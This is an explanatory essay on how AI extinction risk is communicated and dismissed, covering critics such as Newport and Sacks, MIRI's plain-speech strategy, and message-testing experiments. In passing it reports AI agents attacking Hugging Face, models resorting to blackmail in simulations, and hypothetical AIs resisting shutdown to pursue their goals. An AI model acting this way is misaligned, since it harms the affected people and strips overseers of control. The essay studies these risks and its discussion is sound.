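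The question put to Yeomans is a weak argument. If a large impact happens on average once in 100,000 years, there is about a 95% chance of seeing none in 5,000 years of written history. The lack of a recorded impact is therefore what astronomers would expect whether or not they are right. The absence of past AI catastrophes is similarly poor evidence about systems that nobody has built yet.

Some of the ridicule of asteroid defence was fair. At a 1992 workshop at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, many participants relied on an analysis which claimed that small, frequent asteroids were a great danger, though these burn up in the atmosphere. Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, wanted to practise by deflecting an asteroid with a bomb. The organisers kept the press out, and reporters suspected that weapons scientists were looking for work after the Cold War. The Wall Street Journal's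 headline was "Never mind the peace dividend, the killer asteroids are coming!" The suspicion was reasonable, but it also hurt the astronomers at the workshop, who had sound figures for large asteroids and had tried to correct the mistake. AI researchers are in a similar position when their careful case gets the same reception as the wildest version of it.

### Dismissals that give reasons

A reasoned dismissal identifies a step in the argument that fails, which others can check, whereas mockery only remarks on how odd the conclusion sounds. The two often appear together, as in an essay that computer scientist Cal Newport published the day after Anthropic staff went public with their fears in September 2026.

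Newport argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine or whether one is possible. Newport thinks it would take many technical breakthroughs, not just larger versions of the language models behind today's chatbots. AI companies answer that their models will make these breakthroughs themselves by programming better successors. Newport calls this a "trope" that futurists have repeated since the 1960s and a way to discuss science fiction without engaging with technical details.

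Newport attributes the summer's attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to negligence. He thinks the people responsible were so convinced they were in a race for humanity's fate that they took too little care. He expects more "cyber mayhem" rather than catastrophe, and he wants outside intervention. He and someone who fears extinction have different priorities, but they could agree on quite a lot of regulation.

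The central question is whether present AI can do the research that leads to much better AI. Newport asserts that it can't but doesn't argue the point at length. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave AI's growing ability to build its successors as a reason to slow down. One reader replied to Newport that leading models had scored no more than 2% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, early in 2026 and had solved it by September. Solving a benchmark doesn't show that AI can do research, but such fast progress makes "many breakthroughs away" harder to defend. Newport's essay ends closer to mockery, with the remark that the companies' staff are "far too weird" to act reasonably, though that would not make them wrong about the technology.

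Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two other computer scientists, made a more general case in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society because organisations were slow to rebuild their work around them. People are also slow to hand dangerous tasks to new systems. An ability that appears in a laboratory therefore takes time to become power over the world, and ordinary regulation and security can adapt in the meantime. Narayanan and Kapoor would put effort into making society resilient to accidents and misuse. They worry that drastic measures against superintelligence, such as limiting who may build powerful models, would concentrate power.

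The Hugging Face attack counts against part of this argument, since OpenAI's agents did harm before any customer had adopted them. It fits the rest better, because the damage was limited and people had time to respond. Speed is again decisive, because slow adoption by hospitals and banks offers little protection if AI begins to improve itself much faster than institutions can change.

### Is extinction talk a sales pitch?

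Many sceptics think AI companies warn of extinction because it makes their products sound powerful, or because they want rules that only large firms can afford. J. D. Vance, now Vice-President, said in earlier remarks quoted by Soares that regulation would "entrench the tech incumbents". In September 2026 he told reporters that it felt a "bit weird" for AI firms to beg the government to regulate them (Financial Express, *‘Fear plays into China’s hands’*, 2026). David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, has attributed the alarm to a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex". *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks and his fellow podcasters suggested the September backlash was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election season and to competition from open-source AI.

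Sacks also made a more careful point after Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called for a slowdown. He told them to go ahead and stop pretending that they needed anyone's permission. He also told them to stop pretending that their motive was "purely altruistic", since a damaging cyberattack by their products would expose them to enormous legal claims (KIOS's *Trump warns against slowing down AI* (2026)). A company can reply that its rivals would carry on if it stopped alone, and Altman did ask the government for help with international coordination. But Sacks is right that fear of lawsuits, as well as fear of extinction, can lead a company to call for a slowdown.

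Trump made one of the better arguments against the charge that the companies' warnings are marketing. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. If the rules would ruin the companies, asking for them is a poor way to sell chatbots, so Trump and Vance can hardly both be right about what the companies stand to gain. AI shares fell around the world on the Monday after the chief executives spoke. Altman also said he would delay OpenAI's stock market listing until at least 2027 because of safety concerns. Newport, who has no sympathy for these firms, has talked to people close to them and now thinks sincere futurist beliefs drive much of their reckless behaviour.

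The warnings also predate the chatbots that companies now sell. MIRI was founded in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, and turned to the dangers around 2003. Suspicion of chief executives' motives is a good reason to give less weight to what they say, but it doesn't apply to academics who say the same thing and have nothing to sell. It also doesn't refute the argument about loss of control.

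### The "hoax" and after

On 14 September 2026 Trump posted that AI destroying humanity was "a HOAX", that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). He grouped the fear with climate change and the investigation of his links with Russia. He also rang Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference, and assured the audience over speakerphone that the robots would not be taking over.

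None of this addressed whether or how an AI system might escape control. Trump's one argument was that a slowdown would please China, and that would carry some weight even if the danger were real.

Trump's tone softened in the autumn. In November he told CBS that the risks were manageable and that "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China (The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*). On 19 November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management.

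The change was smaller than these quotations suggest. On 13 September, the day before the hoax posts, Trump had already said that "we can put guardrails". In Shenzhen he also promised to oppose "any form of robust regulation", according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*, or "any form of globalist regulation", according to The Standard's *Trump says US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI*. The first version rules out strong American laws, while the second could be aimed only at international ones. Either way, he had stopped describing the danger as imaginary but had not accepted many limits on the companies.

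The effect of the president's mockery is hard to judge. In Quinnipiac's poll two weeks later, most Americans were concerned about human survival, so he had plainly not stopped people from voicing the worry. He may have had more effect on Republican politicians, who would have to contradict him in public to take the risk seriously.

### Rationing strangeness

People who expect ridicule can try to sound less strange. Peter Wildeford gave this advice in *You have a set amount of "weirdness points"* (2014) to effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its time and money. Wildeford argues that listeners take odd opinions less seriously, and that one odd opinion makes everything else a person says seem odder. Listeners will accept only so much strangeness, so speakers should limit their odd opinions to the ones that matter most. Someone who asks friends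 to give away half their income, turn vegan, have their bodies frozen and demand open borders will meet more resistance than someone who asks for only one of these.

Wildeford also recommended dressing conventionally, starting with small requests, and promoting ordinary policies that are nearly as good as radical ones. He drew on the Overton window, the range of opinions people can voice in public without being dismissed as absurd. He applied this advice to AI, suggesting that effective altruists might leave the subject to MIRI and say little about it on 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice site.

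Wildeford called his evidence "not great". Readers objected that the amount of strangeness an audience will tolerate isn't fixed, and that unusual opinions attract the unusual people who take up new ideas early. By 2022 he thought the movement had enough credibility to risk seeming strange, and that strangeness had helped draw attention to neglected subjects such as AI risk. He was unsure whether the post had done more good than harm.

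Moderating a warning can also change what gets done. An official who hears only that AI might help terrorists make a virus may pay for tighter checks on laboratories that sell DNA. Those checks would be useful, but they would do very little about an AI system that escapes its developers' control, even if that was the speaker's main worry.

### Saying it plainly

MIRI took the opposite approach. Its 2024 strategy is to persuade major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI, and it wrote, "We do not want to shift the Overton window, we want to shatter it." MIRI reasoned that plenty of groups were already building coalitions tactfully and that audiences can tell when someone is manipulating them. It also thought that only the full message could justify such a drastic request, since politicians who hear about modest risks will offer modest rules.

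MIRI's *Communications in Hard Mode* allows the organisation's writers to sacrifice respectability but not credibility. They must sound exactly as alarmed as they think the situation warrants, avoid arguments they know to be weak, and never ask for more than they want as a bargaining tactic.

Soares also argues that listeners pick up on shame, so a speaker who treats the danger as an embarrassing private belief invites them to do the same. Courage doesn't require rudeness, in his view, and a speaker can politely disagree with a senator as long as the senator learns what the speaker thinks the main problem is. He objects when people who think there is a large chance of extinction argue that even a tiny chance deserves attention, because audiences have learned to ignore that appeal and it misrepresents the speaker's view.

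His evidence is encouraging but selective, because people who agree to read and endorse a book about extinction are not a representative sample of Washington. He and his co-author approached about seven national security professionals for endorsements of their book. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But few of the famous strangers they emailed replied, and most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment.

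Soares also discusses SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety reports from AI companies. The legislature passed it, but the governor vetoed it. A friend who helped write the bill thought it was slightly too controversial. Soares thought it was too timid, because asking for annual reports makes no sense as a response to a threat of extinction, so the bill looked like ordinary meddling with a young industry. He concedes that the episode fits both views.

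Plain speech also has risks. One reader of MIRI's plans worried that if researchers appeared to make progress on controlling AI, MIRI would lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to its other warnings. A commenter on Soares's essay found it annoying when people present a disputed belief as obvious, and advised stating concerns plainly while acknowledging which parts a listener may doubt. Within MIRI, Lisa Thiergart argued that technical evidence aimed at government scientists and company decision-makers would do more good than philosophical arguments aimed at the public.

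### Can anyone steer the Overton window?

Both strategies could rest on a forecast of how one person's words will change what others feel able to say. In *You Aren't in Charge of the Overton Window*, David Manheim (2026) argues that hardly anyone can make such forecasts. The window fairly describes how people can face consequences for voicing some opinions. But to move it on purpose, a speaker would have to predict how journalists will retell a remark, how opponents will use it, and how everyone else will respond to both.

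Manheim's main example is "Defund the Police", a slogan that some American activists adopted in 2020 in the hope that it would make milder reforms look reasonable. Opponents defined the slogan instead and attributed it to Democrats who had never supported it. Manheim thinks that the arrival of impressive AI prepared the public for talk of extinction, and that years of careful understatement by effective altruists did not. When that AI arrived, the movement sounded less worried than many of its members were.

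He admits that this second story is the kind of tidy hindsight he warns against, and that the years of building credibility seem to have helped. He also accepts that gradual persuasion can work when the audience is well defined and results come quickly, as in a legal campaign. A lobbyist who meets the same ten committee members every month may therefore have good reason to choose words tactically, while a blogger who hides a belief to shift national opinion by 2030 is only guessing that it will work.

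Manheim usually advises people to say what they believe, which seems to support MIRI, and MIRI's own rules exclude plans that depend on how people react to other people's reactions. But MIRI also hoped that calling for unpopular measures would bring them into the Overton window, and that forecast is doubtful in the same way. The better reason for candour is that it gives listeners accurate information and lets them answer the real argument.

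None of these writers bases their case on an experiment. Wildeford asked for market research, Soares relies on dinners and endorsements, and MIRI said that the effectiveness of its interviews and articles was hard to measure. A useful test would have the same speaker present the same facts about AI to similar officials, guardedly to some and bluntly to others, and then check months later what the officials had done. Even that would miss part of the dispute, because one meeting can't show how ten years of bluntness or tact would affect a speaker's reputation.

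## Which messages about AI risk move people, and what gets lost?

People argued for years about how plainly to speak about AI risk, without running experiments. Since 2025 several teams have run them, though on members of the public rather than officials. They found that a warning about AI, even one about extinction, can make people more worried within minutes. But when people have to choose which message would get them to act, they mostly pick ones about jobs and children. The phrases and images that spread furthest also leave out much of what specialists mean.

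### Jobs and children first, extinction last

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) ran the fullest comparison of AI risk messages. Over two days in October 2025 they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person completed fifteen rounds, in which they saw four messages drawn at random and picked the most and the least compelling as a reason to act, for example by signing a petition.

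In maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff, people pick the best and worst messages from each set they see. This avoids a weakness of ordinary polls on AI, in which majorities say they are worried about every item on the list. The simplest way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people picked it as worst from the number of times they picked it as best, then divide by the number of times they saw it. If a message appears 200 times, and people pick it as best 90 times and as worst 30 times, its score is (90 − 30) / 200, or 0.30. Trippenbach and colleagues likewise interpret a score of zero to mean that people picked a message as best and worst about equally often.

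On every screen, respondents pick one message as best and one as worst, so the scores of all 18 messages have to average about zero, however much people like them. The test therefore ranks the messages against each other but can't show that any of them fails. Even if all 18 had persuaded people to contact their representatives, several would still have scored below zero.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. The three messages about children did about equally well, which suggests that the subject works regardless of wording. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People more often picked inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

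Each theme had only three messages, so one unpopular message can pull down a theme's average. People disliked "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore" so much that the mental health theme would have averaged zero without it. Better wording might also have improved the result for existential risk. Trippenbach and colleagues think the theme mattered more than the style, but they acknowledge that they tested only a few of the possible messages.

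They are also campaigners on AI, and write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act. Their result goes against their own experience, which makes it more credible. A large study by a British group seems to have found something similar. *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public* reports that in this study the claim that AI will cause extinction largely failed, while job loss and harm to children motivated people to act. This is a second-hand account by someone who was pleased with the result, so it adds only a little evidence.

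### Promising to sign and signing

Trippenbach and colleagues asked people what would make them act, but did not measure whether they did. Stated intentions and actions can differ widely. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 and offered them a choice of three petitions about automation and AI. Almost 43% said they would sign one, but only about 3% signed the real petition on Change.org, which was linked at the end of the survey. If everyone who signed had first said they would, about 7% of those who said they would sign did so.

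The same survey tested messages about jobs by randomly assigning people to first read one of three statements by an invented politician, or none. One statement predicted worse conditions and fewer jobs and promised to protect workers, another predicted growth and new jobs, and the third combined the two. Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points, the balanced one by 4 points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6 points.

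The statements did not make people more willing to act. Those who read the optimistic or balanced one were about three points less willing to sign a petition. Battiston and colleagues conclude that, overall, political messages about AI change what people want from government but make them less likely to act. They measured these effects within a single survey, so they could not tell whether the changes lasted.

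This is awkward for a campaign built on jobs, and so is a finding from Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups. Participants cared deeply about jobs, but they rarely saw the threat to their own as a reason for political action and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

### Why extinction might put people off

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why messages about extinction do poorly. One comes from terror management theory, which holds that people defend themselves against reminders of death by avoiding them, playing them down and clinging to their existing outlook. Another is that people underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every month is about a thousand times bigger after ten months and a million times bigger after twenty, but few people guess anything close to that. Scenarios in which AI speeds up its own development depend on this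 kind of growth, so they feel far-fetched.

The remaining reason is the self-reference effect, people's tendency to engage with and remember what they can connect to their own lives. A parent can imagine a lonely teenager confiding in a chatbot more easily than an AI takeover, which nobody has lived through.

Trippenbach and colleagues concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that these effects apply to messages about AI, and their own results are evidence against the first. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about existential risk, though both involve mass death. Death is also part of what makes the children theme so strong. People in the focus groups kept returning to Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two American teenagers whose suicides the news had linked to chatbots.

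Self-reference fits the results better. Trippenbach and colleagues discuss *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that changed opinions in the United States. Its audience knew the pictures of Hiroshima, and many people at the time had lived through the Second World War. On this account, it is hard to move people with warnings of extinction by AI mainly because they can't picture it, and a vivid enough example could change that.

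### Hearing the whole argument

A one-sentence survey message can convey little of an idea that usually takes a book to explain. In a few studies, participants received more of the argument, and some changed their minds.

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He then answered questions and objections from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, for about 35 minutes, and questions from the audience for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Kestin and Soares wrote, compares the anonymous answers of 89 people before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but people answered by choosing one of seven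 ranges, so the median moved up by only one range.

People new to the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, and the group's average rose by 12 points. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Similarly, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that AI experts became only slightly more concerned after reading short texts on AI safety, a change small enough that it could be due to chance. Experts may have already heard the arguments and made up their minds, in which case better communication will do little to settle disagreements among them.

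The Harvard result is weak evidence about the general public. The audience had chosen to attend an evening event about a book with that title, and only about half of them answered both surveys. The two people on stage also wrote the study, which had no control group and no follow-up survey a week later.

A better test came from a study of a different question. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it matters if writers describe AI in human terms, for example by writing that a model "thinks". The wording made little or no difference. To check that one session of reading could change anybody's mind at all, the team also gave 97 people a "Doomsday" packet. It had seven or eight pages of excerpts from a paper on catastrophic AI risks, a newspaper article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and an Anthropic report on AI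 models that resorted to blackmail in simulations.

After reading the Doomsday packet, people rated AI's effect on society 0.40 points lower on a five-point scale, a tenth of the scale's range. Their trust in safety testing fell by 0.32. Hou and colleagues had assigned the packets at random, so the roughly 700 people who read neutral articles about AI can serve as a comparison group. Their ratings rose slightly. Compared with this group, the Doomsday packet lowered both ratings by about half a point.

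It is less clear whether the packet made people more afraid of losing control of AI. Agreement with statements about loss of control fell in every group, though least among the Doomsday readers. It probably fell because the statements used after the reading were starker than those used before it, including one that people may be unable to turn off a sufficiently advanced AI. Here too, the measurements came straight after the reading.

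In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, compared four ways of arguing that AI poses a catastrophic risk. He gave each of 100 Americans one short text and asked whether it had changed their concern and their support for regulation. The scale ran from −1 ("less") through 0 ("no change") to 3 ("much more").

| Text | Change in concern | Change in support for regulation |
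|---|---|---|
| Many experts are worried | 1.52 | 1.56 |
| AI takes its goals literally | 1.24 | 1.60 |
| Training AI is like a child hiring an adult to run a company | 1.36 | 1.60 |
| A story in which AI gradually takes over | 1.88 | 2.04 |

People spent about three minutes on the task, and 79% said that they were more concerned afterwards. That figure is almost certainly too high, partly because three of the five possible answers were degrees of "more" and only one was "less". There was also no control group, 20 of the 100 participants were Wilson's friends and family, and participants who had just read an alarming text could guess which answer the researcher hoped for. Only 25 people read each text, so the differences between the four texts could be due to chance, as Wilson says. The story is still the obvious one to test with a larger group, since it did best on both measures.

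### A real example

In summer 2026, the most persuasive argument for taking AI catastrophe seriously was a news event. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women in July and August. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show how they feel about each line as they hear it. The script that supported regulation began with present harms such as job losses and harm to children, moved on to catastrophic risk, and ended with a list of safety rules.

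In the first round, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to take catastrophe seriously. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the second round, Engagious replaced these warnings with a simple account of how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that catastrophic risks no longer struck them as fearmongering.

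This result isn't backed by figures. The second script also admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction, so the Hugging Face story may not be the only reason it worked. Still, the result is a problem for campaigns that simply tell people to worry because experts do. Independent scientists might have done better with conservatives than the heads of AI companies did.

Trippenbach and colleagues predicted in November 2025 that most of the public would probably dismiss a message as bold as "everyone dies", and that building a popular movement around catastrophe would be difficult or even counterproductive. Ten months later, Jacob Coxon's warning of extinction reached an enormous audience. Blaze Media reported that in a Politico poll that week, people on the right and left were equally likely to think AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Americans told CBS News that they wanted to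 slow AI development but not stop it.

The forecast was too pessimistic about attention, and few people seem to have dismissed the warning as absurd. The theory of self-reference may still hold, because by September there was an incident to point to. Trippenbach and colleagues were more accurate about what the attention would lead to, at least in the short run, since voters in October still ranked AI eleventh among 16 issues.

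### Paperclips

Few people will read a packet of articles or go to a talk. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research going back to the 1940s which found that voters are influenced mainly by people they know, and they quote the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who said that "lots of people don't really have world models" and believe what their friends believe. If that is right, a message has to stay intact when someone who hasn't studied the subject repeats it. Memetic framing is meant to solve this problem by putting the message in a form designed to be repeated, such as a slogan, an image or a joke.

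The best-known example is the paperclip maximiser, a superintelligent machine that Nick Bostrom imagined in 2003. Its main goal is to make paperclips, and it turns the Earth and then parts of space into factories for making them. Bostrom's point was that intelligence doesn't bring good values with it, so a very intelligent machine could have a pointless goal. The example also illustrates the idea that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Wilson's text on literal goals gives a more sober example, in which an AI designing a nuclear power station would try to stop people turning it off, "not because it wants to live", but because it could not otherwise finish the design.

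Someone who knows only the paperclip joke will correctly remember that a harmless goal can end in disaster. But they may also conclude that the danger lies in giving a stupid order, and that a sensible engineer would tell the machine to stop at a million. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom explains why that limit might not work. A machine told to make exactly a million paperclips can never be completely certain that it has counted correctly, so it might keep gathering resources to check.

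On the forum LessWrong, where Eliezer Yudkowsky and others developed many of these arguments, people now call the paperclip maximizer a "squiggle maximizer". They changed the name because readers thought the idea was about someone instructing an AI to make paperclips. The intended worry was that developers can't control which goal a system picks up in training, and that it might end up pursuing something as pointless as a tiny molecular squiggle. The new name is more accurate but has not caught on elsewhere, perhaps because a paperclip is easier to picture.

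None of these studies tested the paperclip thought experiment. Wilson's text on literal goals, which uses King Midas and a program that paused Tetris to avoid losing, raised concern the least of the four texts, though the difference could be due to chance.

### The Terminator

For much of the public, James Cameron's Terminator films are the closest thing to a briefing on AI safety. In them, a military computer network called Skynet becomes self-aware, and its operators try to shut it down. It responds by starting a nuclear war, then hunts the survivors with robots that look like people.

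Much like the systems specialists fear, Skynet is powerful and resists being turned off. The rest of the plot is a poor guide to their concerns. Skynet sets out to exterminate people because it sees them as its enemy, whereas Bostrom's machine is indifferent to them. The films also have a human resistance that wins battles, while people who expect extinction from superintelligence mostly think humans would have no chance of fighting back.

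Wilson often heard from doubters that AI is "just a machine" with no desires, and so has no reason to turn malicious. In the films the machine wakes up, which these doubters find silly. The power station example is a better reply to them than anything in the films because it doesn't depend on the machine waking up.

The films can still help people take in strange news. After hearing about Hugging Face, participants in Engagious's groups mentioned *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *I, Robot* and particular episodes of *Star Trek*, as some of Pew's respondents had in 2025. Trippenbach and colleagues agree that such stories give people a familiar way to imagine losing control of AI, but worry that heroes and killer robots make an AI takeover feel to audiences like something from a superhero story.

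People will think of the Terminator whatever campaigners say, and if campaigners don't mention it, an official or a reporter will. It probably makes more sense to raise it first and explain which part is realistic. The second Engagious script partly did this by acknowledging the Hollywood comparison before describing a real attack.

### "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, is a slogan that summarises a long argument. They argue that developers grow AI systems through training and don't know how to give them particular goals, so a machine far more capable than people would end up pursuing goals its makers never intended. It would use the world's resources for those goals, people would die as a side effect, and nobody could stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know how this would happen. They compare it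 to a beginner playing a chess computer, who can't predict its moves but can predict that it will win.

The claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* covers superintelligence built with anything like present techniques and present understanding. The "if" in the title makes it a warning about a choice rather than a prophecy. The "anyone" matters politically because it means that beating China to superintelligence would be no protection. But people who read only the title have to guess what "it" is, and some may think of the chatbot on their phone. They also miss the condition about present techniques, so they may think the claim is that nobody could ever build superintelligence safely.

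The title accurately reflects the authors' near certainty, but it doesn't represent the field. Most AI researchers are not close to certain, and the median estimate in the AI Impacts survey was 5%. The paperclip joke has the opposite fault, because it often garbles an argument that many specialists take seriously. A campaigner who wants to be accurate has to check a slogan against both its source and what other experts think of that source.

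### Spread against accuracy

A phrase spreads when it is short and vivid and needs no explanation. An accurate claim about AI risk usually comes with a probability, some conditions and a definition or two, which make it longer and duller. To keep their whole audience, campaigners generally have to cut some of these qualifications, and doing so generally misleads some people.

A long argument doesn't reach most people intact either. Suppose that an argument has four steps, and that each step has an 80% chance of surviving each time someone retells it. After three retellings, a slogan with one step has about a 51% chance of surviving, while the full argument has only about a 7% chance. Most people at the end of the chain will hear either a slogan or a fragment of the argument, and if campaigners publish only the full version, the people who retell it will decide which fragment gets passed on.

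This is a good reason for experts to write the short version themselves. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement in 2023 was short enough for newspapers to print in full, and hundreds of experts thought it accurate enough to sign, partly because it claimed so little.

### Can a frame chosen for reach follow expert judgement?

An expert-led campaign can test slogans without difficulty when they only advertise a priority that experts have already settled, but problems arise if it uses the results to choose its subject. Based on the ranking by Trippenbach and colleagues, a campaign should talk about jobs. But the AI researchers in the London survey put misuse well ahead of job loss, and the specialists consulted by Saeri and colleagues chose weapons and cyberattacks most often.

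Trippenbach and colleagues reply that the way a risk is framed need not determine the policy that follows. Anger about a teenager's suicide could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would also help against catastrophic risks. They compare AI with the environment, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually merged into one political agenda. They admit this might not happen with AI. A government could stop at age limits for chatbots, or opponents could dismiss the whole campaign as a moral panic.

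The focus groups give this idea some support. In the first round, participants backed all six proposed measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reporting and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. Conservatives disliked the idea of "more regulation" but grudgingly accepted the specific rules. If the wider public is similar, campaigners could win these measures by talking about jobs and children.

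Some policies, however, address only one of the dangers. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, people who read the pessimistic statement about jobs were more likely to want a robot tax than people who read the optimistic one. A robot tax might help a warehouse worker who loses a job, but it would do nothing about loss of control. Campaigners who want an international halt to work on superintelligence therefore still have to talk about extinction, as MIRI does, even if that message does poorly in tests.

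## Does attention to one AI risk take attention from others?

Campaigners who lead with jobs or children, because those messages do best in tests, may be drawing attention away from extinction risk. People who work on bias or fraud have the opposite complaint, that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Researchers have tested parts of the claim that attention to one AI risk reduces attention to others, mostly by measuring how worried people are.

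### The same complaint from two sides

Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* is a well-known case against extinction warnings. The editorial appeared in June 2023, shortly after the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk. It argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build one, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. It also argued that the idea lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

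*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects complaints that warnings about existential risk distract from AI's current problems. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru sees the warnings as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. But Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, also wanted attention on current problems, and he would have had little reason to play down the warnings if Meta gained from them.

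Many people worried about extinction fear the reverse, that attention to everyday concerns will take attention from extinction. Transformer reports that the AI safety field has historically avoided everyday concerns partly because they might push extinction out of legislation altogether. Anton Leicht has a version of this fear, about a movement that takes up everyone's grievances.

Both complaints are right only if attention is limited, the various AI risks compete for the same share of it, and a risk that loses attention ends up with weaker laws or less money.

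### Does worry run out?

Some psychologists think people have a "finite pool of worry", so that a new threat pushes out older ones. This idea seemed to fit the years after the 2008 financial crisis, when researchers found that economic trouble had displaced some concern about climate change.

The Covid pandemic was a harder test. For *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19* (2021), Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020, about three months into lockdown. Answers to three of the four questions about how serious climate change was did not measurably change. The average answer to the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", fell by only 0.10 on a five-point scale. During the lockdown, 55% thought climate change was a bigger threat to the world's future than Covid, and 33% thought the opposite.

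Evensen and colleagues also looked at about 124 million tweets from the UK. The share that mentioned "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% between March and August 2020, even though people were about as worried about climate change as before.

Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found the same split in the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to Covid, they paid less to climate change but did not worry about it less. Sisco and colleagues conclude that there may be a finite pool of attention, but find little evidence for a finite pool of worry. *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* presents a drop in climate tweets as support for a finite pool of worry, but tweet counts measure what people discuss, so the drop fits a finite pool of attention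 just as well.

Climate change may also be a special case. Evensen and colleagues suggest that by 2020 it had become a permanent worry for many Britons, which would explain why the worry weakened during the 2008 recession but not during the pandemic. For most people, extinction by AI is a much newer worry and may be easier to displace.

### What extinction headlines do to other worries

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran the most direct test of the distraction claim. Their three online experiments, run between February and June 2024, had 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

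In each experiment, one group read five news headlines with opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity, another read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in style. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, or how large their impact would be.

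The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines on the average rating. A dash means Hoes and Gilardi did not report that measure for that experiment.

| What people rated | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
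| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If extinction warnings distracted people, the figures in the lower three rows should be negative, but only one is. After the extinction headlines in May, people rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. However, Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four of that many tests would look significant by chance. Once they corrected for this, the May result fell just short of statistical significance, and the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. Judging by the June figures, a fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely. Only the two increases in the top row and the 0.18 increase in February clearly survived the correction, and the February increase runs against the distraction claim.

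People also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, even after reading about extinction. This makes it less likely that a few alarming articles would reverse the public's priorities.

The experiments are limited because participants read five headlines once, which is very different from months of news. Participants also gave ratings, so they could raise every rating at the same time without having to choose between risks. Hoes and Gilardi's article reports whether stories about extinction reduce concern about immediate harms, but not whether stories about immediate harms reduce concern about extinction. The data are public and could be used to check this.

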